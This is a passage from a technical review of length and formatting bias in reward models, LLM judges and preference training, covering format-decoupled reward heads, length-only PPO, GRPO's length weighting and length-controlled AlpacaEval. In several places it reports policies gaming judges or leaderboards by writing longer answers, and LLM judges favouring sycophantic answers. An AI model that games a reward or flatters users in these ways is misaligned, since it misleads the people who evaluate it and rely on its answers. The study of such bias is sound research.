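To reduce format bias, Zhang and colleagues deleted every preference pair that contained bold text or a list, which removed 57% of their data. Format then had almost no effect on the reward model's scores, but the model's accuracy on the harder chat questions of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

Their alternative keeps the data and gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality ($r^A$) and one for format ($r^D$). The sum of the two has to predict the human or GPT-4 label. An additional loss steers format into the second output:

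$$\mathcal{L}_C = \left|\rho(r^A, n)\right| - \rho(r^D, n)$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the feature appears in an answer, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. The loss is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with $n$ and the format score is perfectly correlated with it. After training, developers can discard the format score.

The method initially worked poorly for bold text, which appears in fewer than 2% of answers. Many batches contained none, so the correlation was unstable, and accuracy on the harder chat questions dropped to 63.3%. The researchers then grouped the pairs by whether they contained the feature and skipped the extra loss when a batch had none. With that change, the reward model chose bold text 50.5% of the time and lists 53%, and its accuracy on those questions was 72.8%, slightly above the original.

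The test showed no apparent drawback to this fix, but it could have missed one because Zhang and colleagues had removed the RewardBench pairs in which only one answer had the formatting. If better answers do use lists more often, a reward model that ignores lists loses some useful information, and the loss would show up in those pairs. Other researchers instead edit a finished reward model. *SteerRM* (2026), for example, targets the model's internal representations of formatting.

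### Do people share the preference?

Zhang and colleagues count people among the biased judges, but they did not run the removal test on them. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, they found that the preferred answers more often contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks. Those answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160, so people may have been choosing them for their content. Unlike GPT-4, these voters did not favor emojis and links. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 French votes and found that bold text was the formatting feature most strongly associated with winning, even after adjusting for length.

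In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave people and LLM judges the same pairs. Each pair presented the same content once as plain prose and once in Markdown, the codes that chat interfaces turn into headings, bullets and bold text. On 30 pairs, human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3-70B 73%. Only GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human figure.

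The human data in this comparison comes from only two annotators, one of whom was Soumik. One chose Markdown in 63% of the pairs and the other in 50%, which is also what guessing would produce. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik excluded the votes of a third volunteer, who had picked the first answer in all 30 pairs. The paper reports a margin of error of 13 points, so the true human rate could plausibly be 70%. Gemini 2.5 Pro would still be far above that rate, but Llama would not.

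The evidence on the judges themselves is stronger. On 50 pairs of answers, each shown in both orders, Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown more often than prose by 68 percentage points. It slightly preferred the shorter of two answers when the longer one added only filler, so a judge can have a strong format bias without favoring longer answers. Asking Claude to reason step by step before answering reduced the preference for Markdown from 68 points to 49.

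### Taking human choices as the standard

A larger study reached a different conclusion about lists. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features that preference training might encourage:

- length, meaning wordiness that adds nothing
- structure, such as numbered or bulleted lists
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

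The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Most of these features can't be deleted from a text, so GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add the feature. Rewriting can also change other things, such as tone, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the result again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because it required specialist knowledge.

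They report skew and miscalibration for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration is the share in which its choice differs from that of the human majority. A model with a skew of 90% may therefore agree with the majority more often than one with a skew of 50%.

The four reward models in the study preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. The models disagreed with people in only about 15% of pairs, although their preference would count as a severe bias if the standard were 50%. The models were almost neutral on jargon, choosing it 47.5% of the time, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and people chose it 33.7% of the time, so people mostly rejected padding when it added nothing.

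Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with people in 39.4% of pairs. LLM judges preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time when people were evenly split.

People clearly preferred structure in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study but barely preferred Markdown in Soumik's. Majority voting explains part of the difference, because if each person independently chose the structured version 80% of the time, a majority of three would choose it about 90% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used short, single-sentence questions, whereas a fifth of Soumik's were creative writing tasks, where few readers want bullet points. And an instruction to make an answer "more structured" may improve its organization as well as its layout. Given the sizes of the two studies, the finding that people like structure is better supported.

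The reward models' preferences partly reflect their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models tended to favor the five features (average correlation +0.36), while people slightly disfavored them (−0.12).

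To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues generated new training pairs and used between 500 and 1,000 per feature. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. The winner stayed the same. A reward model trained on enough of these pairs learns that jargon, for example, does not make a poor answer better. The changes below are in percentage points.

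| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement was for vagueness and jargon. The small gain for length could easily be due to chance.

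The correction probably did some harm on structure, although that change is also within the margin of error. The reward models' preferences on structure had matched people's before the correction. The new pairs put every added list in a losing answer, and the models then chose structure less often than people did. This kind of overcorrection is hard to avoid without first finding out what people want.

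### When people are more easily swayed than the judges

People sometimes favor a formatting feature more than LLM judges do. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) had users upload a dataset and compare two complete reports written by AI agents. Three LLM judges then evaluated 500 of the same comparisons. People chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, 13 points more often than the judges did on average. People and judges differed by less than three points in how often they chose the report with more tables or more words.

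In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these, while the three judges chose it in 67.6% to 78.4%. These rates favor the judges, because their own opinions determined which report counted as more correct. With only 37 comparisons, the 40.5% is also compatible with an even split, but people showed no sign of favoring correctness over better figures. Charts contain information, unlike bold text, so some of the preference for figures may be justified.

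Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had found something similar with deliberately flawed text. They asked GPT-4 to answer 40 general-knowledge questions in twelve ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English. Crowd workers, experts, GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared the answers. Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, where a higher rating means more wins.

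| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

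Crowd workers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 all rated a 100-word answer with several minor errors above a correct 50-word answer, while experts rated the two about the same. The crowd workers also preferred the longer answer when its errors were major. One such answer advised drinking ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The 55-point gap in the crowd workers' ratings corresponds to the wrong answer winning about 58% of the time. Both language models rated a fluent answer with major errors above a correct one in bad English, but the experts rated the correct answer higher.

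The experiment did not vary lists or bold text, and a 50-word answer omits things a reader might want. The human judgments were also noisy, and crowd workers and experts agreed barely more than chance would predict. But the experiment helps explain why appearance can matter so much. Wu and Aji conclude that crowd workers did not check facts adequately, and raters who can't tell whether the content is right have to judge it on something else.

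Asking for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language made GPT-4 noticeably better at penalizing factual errors, but it did not significantly help the crowd workers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's labels show relatively weak format preferences for a similar reason, because GPT-4 scored those answers separately on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Even so, the reward model they trained on that dataset strongly preferred bold text and lists.

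### The case for style

In *Style and information*, a textbook chapter published by Manning, Lambert answers the criticism that preference training is "just style transfer" by arguing that style and information are intertwined, and that people have always valued a good retelling of known facts. Lambert's example is the Llama 3 Instruct models, which are generally agreed to have done very well on Chatbot Arena because they were more fun to talk to. Lambert writes that making models more fun would be "delivered value" even if preference training did nothing else.

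This is a reasonable defense of what users choose for themselves. Someone who enjoys a lively answer benefits from it, even if it contains no more facts. The defense is weaker when an LLM judge with different tastes chooses for the user, or when users don't know what they are giving up. For example, the crowd workers who preferred the answer recommending ten cups of coffee didn't get more value from it.

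There is also some evidence that structure helps people understand what they read. *Plain language summaries*, a review of research on medical summaries for the public, describes an experiment in which Santesso and colleagues tested a more structured format for such summaries. Readers of the new format did better on a test of what they had learned and found the format more accessible. But the new format also stated results as numbers, so the improvement may not have come from the layout.

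Readers' comments are more mixed. In *Plain Language Summarization of Environmental Health Research Using Generative AI*, participants found bulleted AI-written summaries easier to skim than narrative ones, but some said the bulleted summaries were fragmented and oversimplified the research. The bulleted summaries were also half as long and used simpler language, so again layout was not the only difference.

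A knowledge test like the one Santesso and colleagues used can help separate readability from appearance because it measures what readers know rather than what they prefer. The removal tests show that formatting changes a judge's choice, but they can't distinguish a list that helps readers from one that only looks impressive, since the judge would choose either. Adding human votes shows whether a judge chooses formatted answers more often than people do, but not whether formatting leaves people better informed. To settle the matter, researchers would have to give readers the same words with and without formatting and then test what they understood.

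In a few cases, formatting could not have made the response easier to read. One task in the AlpacaEval data asks for the category of a news headline. Two models gave the same answer, "Arts & Culture", and GPT-4 preferred the one in bold. The answer had nothing to skim or organize, so only its appearance can explain the preference.

Other cases suggest that judges favor formatting because it makes answers easier to read. Soumik found that the LLM judges' preference for Markdown depended on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it every time for mathematics. For creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred plain prose. A judge that favored bold text and bullets only for their appearance would probably favor them in stories too. Soumik accepts that the judges may be responding to a real advantage in technical answers, but the human comparison can't confirm this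 because it isn't broken down by topic. If the advantage is real, a reward model trained to ignore formatting everywhere would misjudge mathematics answers.

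## How much of the reinforcement-learning gain is length

When Singhal and colleagues trained policies with PPO on their three reward models, all three policies wrote longer answers than the SFT models they started from, and their rewards also rose. On WebGPT, the average length went from 100 tokens to 230. Because these reward models tended to favor longer answers, the higher rewards could have come from longer answers, better answers, or both.

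### Comparing answers of similar length

To separate the effect of length from other sources of reward gain, the researchers sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide, so that they compared only answers of about the same length. Within each bin, they subtracted the SFT model's average reward from the trained policy's. They then averaged these differences across bins, giving more weight to bins with more answers from the two models combined, and called the result the non-length reward gain. Dividing it by the total rise in reward gives the share of the gain that does not come from length.

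An invented example with only two bins shows how the calculation works. Each model writes 100 answers.

| | Short answers | Their average reward | Long answers | Their average reward | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 0.0 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| After training | 20 | 0.1 | 80 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The overall average rises by 0.7, but short and long answers each improve by only 0.1. The non-length gain is therefore 0.1, or about 14% of the total. The other 86% comes from writing long answers more often.

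The actual results differed a lot between datasets:

| Dataset | Total rise in reward | Non-length gain | Non-length share | Non-length share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |

The Bradley-Terry formula can roughly convert these reward gains into predicted preference rates. On WebGPT, the overall gain of 0.82 means raters would be predicted to prefer the trained policy's answer about 69% of the time. Among answers of similar length, the gain is 0.02 and the predicted rate is 50.5%, which is almost no preference. The predicted rate for RLCD is 72% overall and 56% at similar length, and for Stack it is 71% and 62%.

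The 2% figure for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks because the SFT and PPO models' answer lengths barely overlapped. Only length bins with answers from both models can be compared, so the estimate depends on unusually long SFT answers and unusually short PPO ones. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The non-length share on WebGPT rose to 15%, but mainly because the total gain fell to 0.20. The non-length gain was 0.03, about the same as before.

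The non-length share for Stack might have been smaller with a higher token limit. The SFT model's answers were already close to the limit of 256 tokens, so the policy had little room to increase its reward by writing more.

These figures are all shares of the reward gain and don't measure quality. Useful additions to a response count as length, and any reward for bold text or a confident tone counts as non-length gain.

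In one published WebGPT example, training both corrected the answer and padded it heavily. A multiple-choice question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model wrongly answered "paper cups and plastic cups". The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then added more than a hundred words about magnetic separation, glass, plastic and salt. The calculation compares this answer with the SFT model's long answers, so the correction counts as a non-length gain only if the reward model scores this answer higher.

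### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also tried removing the reward model altogether. They ran PPO with a reward that depends only on the number of tokens in the answer:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly $L$ tokens gets a reward of 1, and an answer half as long or one and a half times as long gets 0.5. A false answer gets the same reward as a true one of the same length. Training still included the KL penalty, which was the only thing that discouraged the policy from producing nonsense.

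They compared the result with ordinary PPO, with the same length-only training without the KL penalty, and with sampling eight answers from the SFT model and keeping the longest, which requires no further training. Simulated annotators then chose between each method's answers and the SFT model's on 500 new prompts. Average lengths in tokens are in parentheses.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
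| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only PPO | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only PPO without KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The length-only reward therefore did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs.

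The last row of the table shows that the annotators did not just pick the longer answer. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The pattern is the same on RLCD. Keeping the longest sample probably tends to select answers in which the model repeated itself or wandered off topic. PPO changes how the model writes, which may produce answers that are longer because they contain more information.

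The researchers suspect that this works because of the KL penalty. Repetitive text is improbable under the SFT model and so incurs a large penalty, while adding description reaches the target length with a smaller one. The weaker results without the penalty on WebGPT and RLCD fit this explanation, but those answers were also much longer, and the annotators may have disliked their length instead. On Stack, every method won 57% to 59% of the time at about 250 tokens, so the choice of method hardly mattered there.

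The experiment suggests that the learned reward models added little that these annotators could detect beyond encouraging longer answers. On WebGPT, ordinary PPO used almost twice as many tokens as the length-only policy, and their results differed by two points. The gains from PPO may still be worthwhile, since a more descriptive answer can be a better one. The annotators were prompted versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an older OpenAI model, and they may have missed improvements that a careful human reader would notice, such as fewer factual errors.

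### Restraining length during PPO

If length is an easy way to raise the reward, blocking it might force the policy to find better ones. Singhal and colleagues tested four changes to PPO that left the reward model as it was:

- **Stronger KL penalty.** They raised the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. Higher values kept training from converging.
- **Length penalty.** They added $(1 - \mathrm{len}(y)/N)\,\sigma$ to the reward, where $N$ is roughly the SFT model's average length and $\sigma$ is a running estimate of how much rewards vary. An answer of twice that length loses one standard deviation of reward.
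- **Dropping long outputs.** If an answer exceeded the SFT average by more than 24 tokens, they replaced it with another from the same batch, so that no update encouraged it.
- **Reward scaling.** They subtracted a running average from each reward and divided by $\sigma$, a common way to stabilize training that does not target length.

For each change to PPO, the table shows how much of ordinary PPO's reward gain remained and how often the resulting policy beat ordinary PPO. For comparison, the SFT models beat ordinary PPO 42% of the time on WebGPT and Stack and 37% on RLCD.

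| Dataset | Change to PPO | Answer length (tokens) | Reward gain kept | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | None | 230 | 100% | 50% |
| | Stronger KL penalty | 120 | 56% | 45% |
| | Dropping long outputs | 127 | 46% | 48% |
| | Reward scaling | 128 | 57% | 49% |
| Stack | None | 257 | 100% | 50% |
| | Stronger KL penalty | 250 | 36% | 45% |
| | Reward scaling | 249 | 51% | 46% |
| RLCD | None | 94 | 100% | 50% |
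| | Stronger KL penalty | 97 | 73% | 43% |
| | Length penalty | 72 | 73% | 44% |
| | Reward scaling | 82 | 55% | 41% |

The four missing runs failed because the reward never rose. The length penalty failed on WebGPT and Stack, and dropping long outputs failed on Stack and RLCD.

Limiting length did the least harm on WebGPT. Reward scaling lost 43% of the reward gain and shortened answers by about 100 tokens, yet annotators were almost evenly split between the shorter and longer answers. Most of the lost reward was evidently for length that the annotators did not value. On RLCD, every successful change lost six to nine points. Answers there were short to begin with, so the additional words may have been useful.

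The KL penalty is an imprecise way to control length because it penalizes every departure from the SFT model, including improvements. On RLCD, the stronger penalty produced slightly longer answers that won less often. The penalty can still help when answers keep getting longer during training. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), plain PPO drove answers toward the maximum generation length, while PPO with a KL penalty kept them shorter.

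None of the four changes reduced response length to the SFT model's level, and the share of the gain due to length stayed similar. The researchers concluded that the reward models were the main source of the problem. Their experiments with rebalanced training data had shown that a better reward model could sometimes lead to shorter answers that the annotators preferred.

### A smaller effect with human raters

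In the 2020 summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, people compared the summaries, and most of the gain survived a correction for length. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the human choices, with two inputs: which policies had written the summaries, and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. It can be written as

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = q_A - q_B + \gamma\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

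where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the estimated quality of each policy, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the summary lengths, and $\gamma$ measures how much length sways the raters. If the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, and what remains is the length-controlled preference.

For the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about two-thirds of reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training remained after accounting for length. The reinforcement-learning model also beat the supervised one at every summary length examined.

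The same models summarized news articles, which they had not been trained to do, and raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy averaged 5.25 with summaries of 175 characters, while the supervised model averaged 4.41 with 127 characters. In the regressions, an additional 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.38 higher for the supervised model and 0.87 higher for the policy. Depending on which slope applies, the policy's additional 48 characters account for 0.18 to 0.42 of the 0.84-point gap, or about a fifth to a half.

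On the Reddit summaries, raters also scored coverage, accuracy and coherence separately. The trained models did better on all three, with the largest gain in coverage. A longer summary can cover more of a post, but length alone does not make it more accurate or easier to follow.

Several differences could explain why length mattered less here than on WebGPT. The task limited summaries to 48 tokens, which left little room for padding. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters and monitored them closely, and the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Later rounds of labeling also included summaries from policies already trained with PPO, so the reward model was trained on the kind of text it would later score. A stricter KL penalty is an unlikely explanation, because the coefficient was 0.05, close to the 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used.

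The two studies' figures also estimate different quantities. The two-thirds that remained in the first is a share of a human win rate, and the 2% to 53% in the second is a share of a reward.

### Newer models and reward models

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) still describes the 2023 experiments as "the cleanest precedent" for a quality gain that turns out to come mostly from length. But those experiments used 7-billion-parameter Llama models from early 2023 and trained only a small set of added weights for 150 to 200 steps. On WebGPT and RLCD, training cut answers off at 156 tokens, while the tests allowed 256. A policy that had learned to fill its 156 tokens without finishing would keep writing past that limit in the tests, so this mismatch may explain some of the growth to 230 tokens on WebGPT.

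Two studies from 2026 trained stronger models with a much better reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The first, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026), applied GRPO to two of Alibaba's already post-trained Qwen3 models. It also tested a variant that scales down the reward for longer answers. An LLM judge scored both benchmarks below. The scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, are not corrected for length, while the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates. Average lengths in tokens are in parentheses.

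| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| | GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| | GRPO with length scaling | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| | GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| | GRPO with length scaling | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

Ordinary GRPO roughly doubled the length of answers. For the smaller model, it raised the Arena-Hard score, which was not corrected for length, by 19 points but lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 6.

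The length-scaled variant shows that the extra tokens were unnecessary. The larger model's Arena-Hard score rose by nearly 16 points while its answers stayed the same length. On WebGPT, by contrast, hardly any of the reward gain remained at equal length. The content may still have improved by less than the 16 points suggest, because this Arena-Hard score does not correct for formatting either, and the length-controlled gains on AlpacaEval were only 4 to 6 points.

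In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO and no KL penalty, using 5,000 open-ended chat prompts and the Skywork reward model. For comparison, they trained another copy on mathematics problems, with a program that checked the answers. On Arena-Hard, the chat-trained model scored 79.4 and the mathematics-trained one 64.2. Correcting for length and Markdown formatting lowered the scores to 77.0 and 62.8, which narrowed the gap only from about 15 points to 14.

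Comparing the two runs with each other is better than comparing the model before and after training, because the base model often failed to give a proper answer. About a quarter of its Arena-Hard responses ran to the 4,096-token limit. The experiments also included Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. Training it with chat prompts and the reward model raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 20.8% to 35.1%.

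Length contributed more to the gains at some stages of training than at others. Between the fifth and tenth passes over the chat prompts, the Qwen model's raw AlpacaEval win rate rose by 11.9 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 2.7. Over the next five passes, the raw rate rose by 10.4 points and the length-controlled rate by 16.1. This is a single run, but it suggests that the share of a gain due to length can depend on when training stops.

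This model's performance on problems with checkable answers is the best evidence that it learned more than a new style. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, although only about 4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so better-formatted final answers explain little of the improvement. Answers to these problems also stayed close to their original length.

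The size of the conversational gain is less certain because it depends on the judge. Yin and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge for their main results. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers, the chat-trained model's lead on Arena-Hard fell from 15 points to 8.

The reward models probably explain much of the contrast with the 2023 results. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares two reward models while keeping the rest of the training the same. The policy trained with the better reward model scored an average of about 13 points higher on a newer version of Arena-Hard and gave shorter answers.

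A capable model can still exploit length if the reward allows it. *How2Everything* (2026) describes training Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models to write step-by-step instructions, with a judge model's score as the main reward. Without a separate reward for matching the length of a reference answer, the models' outputs reached 1.34 to 1.53 times the reference length. Their scores rose sharply, which the researchers considered consistent with gaming the judge through length. With the length reward, outputs stayed close to the reference length and scores still improved.

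### Length growth from the training loss

Responses can also get longer for reasons unrelated to the reward model's preferences. During the preference training described in NVIDIA's report on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), responses quickly grew longer, mostly in the private reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The reward model scored only the final answer, so it could not have rewarded the longer reasoning directly. The reasoning may have grown because it led to better answers, but the training loss itself may also have caused the growth.

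Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified such a cause in GRPO. The method first computes an advantage for each answer, which is positive if the answer scored above its group's average and negative if it scored below. It then divides the answer's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens. Each token in answer $i$ therefore gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\hat{A}_i}{|o_i|}$$

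where $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage and $|o_i|$ is the length. Suppose two answers to a mathematics problem are both wrong, and each has an advantage of −1. If one has 100 tokens and the other 400, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the first and −0.0025 in the second. The update discourages the long answer's tokens only a quarter as strongly, so wrong answers tend to become longer over many updates. For correct answers the effect is reversed, and the shorter one gets the stronger encouragement per token.

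To test this, they removed the division by length, along with another scaling step that gave too much weight to very easy and very hard problems. They called the result Dr. GRPO and trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with each version. At first, answers got longer under both as the reward rose. Once the reward gains slowed, ordinary GRPO kept making answers longer, while Dr. GRPO largely stopped. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was no lower.

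Other measurements fit this account. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), wrong answers grew longer under GRPO while correct ones stayed about the same length. *R²PO* (2026) reports the same pattern, but smaller, on 100 grade-school problems after a short training run. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212.

PPO can have the same flaw. Its standard formula does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five of the popular open-source versions they checked do. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a similar result for PPO with common settings and a loss averaged over the answer's tokens. The loss is smaller for longer answers when the final reward is negative and for shorter answers when it is positive.

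One of the five versions was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, so the loss might have contributed to the growth in length they observed. Their bin analysis cannot rule this out, because if the loss made answers longer for reasons unrelated to the reward, a reward model that favors length would still score them higher, and the calculation would attribute the gain to length. However, they also ran PPO with a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores fell slightly as answers grew longer, and that policy's answers did not get longer. In that run, at least, the loss alone was not enough to make answers longer.

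Training data also affects response length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a vision-language model trained with the same algorithm on different datasets. Its responses grew longer when the data included difficult mathematics problems and collapsed to very short ones when it did not.

The runs by Yin and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the reward. Their version of PPO gives every token in a batch the same weight, so the weighting does not reduce the penalty on long, low-scoring answers. They trained one model on questions from many subjects, mostly scientific and technical, with a verifier that checked only the final answer, and another on the same questions with the Skywork reward model. On AlpacaEval, the median answer was about 440 tokens with the verifier and 528 with the reward model, an increase of about a fifth. After training on mathematics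 problems, the median AlpacaEval answer was about 440 tokens with the verifier and 400 with the reward model. The reward model therefore lengthened AlpacaEval answers only after training on the broader questions, where an answer can vary in more than its final result.

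## Rankings that hold length and style fixed

Most public rankings of chat models are based on pairwise comparisons, which longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win. Several now include a second score that estimates how each model would do if length, and sometimes formatting, made no difference. A few models move ten places or more when ranked by the second score instead of the first.

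### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval gives the evaluated model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, the same 805 instructions. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. The designers randomized the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because the human judgments they analyzed showed similar biases. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their models' rankings by making them write longer answers.

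Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if the two answers were always equally long. They first fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \succ b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right) \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The first term is the difference in strength between the evaluated model $m$ and the baseline $b$. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how much that difference affects the verdict. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, levels off, so each additional stretch of text counts for less. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is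 the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ lets that difficulty affect the two models differently.

The second step is to set the length term to zero, compute the probability for every instruction again, and average the results.

Suppose a hypothetical model is weaker than the baseline, with a model term of −0.4, and the last term is zero for the instruction it is given. The model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is 0.8. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term is 0.61. The sum is 0.21, which gives a win rate of 55%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the win rate falls to 40%. If the answer were two standard deviations longer, the length term would grow to only 0.77.

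The regression can separate strength from length because a model's strength term is the same for every instruction, while the difference in length varies. If a model does better on the instructions where it writes much more than the baseline, the regression attributes the improvement to length.

The controlled score still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and a score of 60% becomes 40% when the two models are swapped. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing by length, lose these properties. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the instructions once, from all models together, and fitted the other terms separately for each model. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore leaves the older scores unchanged.

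To test the method, they asked six models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the results with those from the ordinary prompt. The table gives raw and length-controlled win rates for four of the models under each prompt.

| Model | Concise: raw | controlled | Ordinary: raw | controlled | Detailed: raw | controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
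| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

The adjustment worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. It did less for the other two, whose detailed answers still scored about 12 points above their concise ones, down from 14 or 15. The detailed answers may really have been better, or the regression may have removed too little. After the adjustment, a one-line request for detail still brought Claude 2.1 level with GPT-4's ordinary answers.

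Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, gained the most on the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, with answers little more than half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4% and climbed five places. Some open models with preference training fell. One of them, a Mistral model from Snorkel whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0% and fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias.

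The ranking also moved closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. Across 38 models that appeared on both, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order. The improvement was not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

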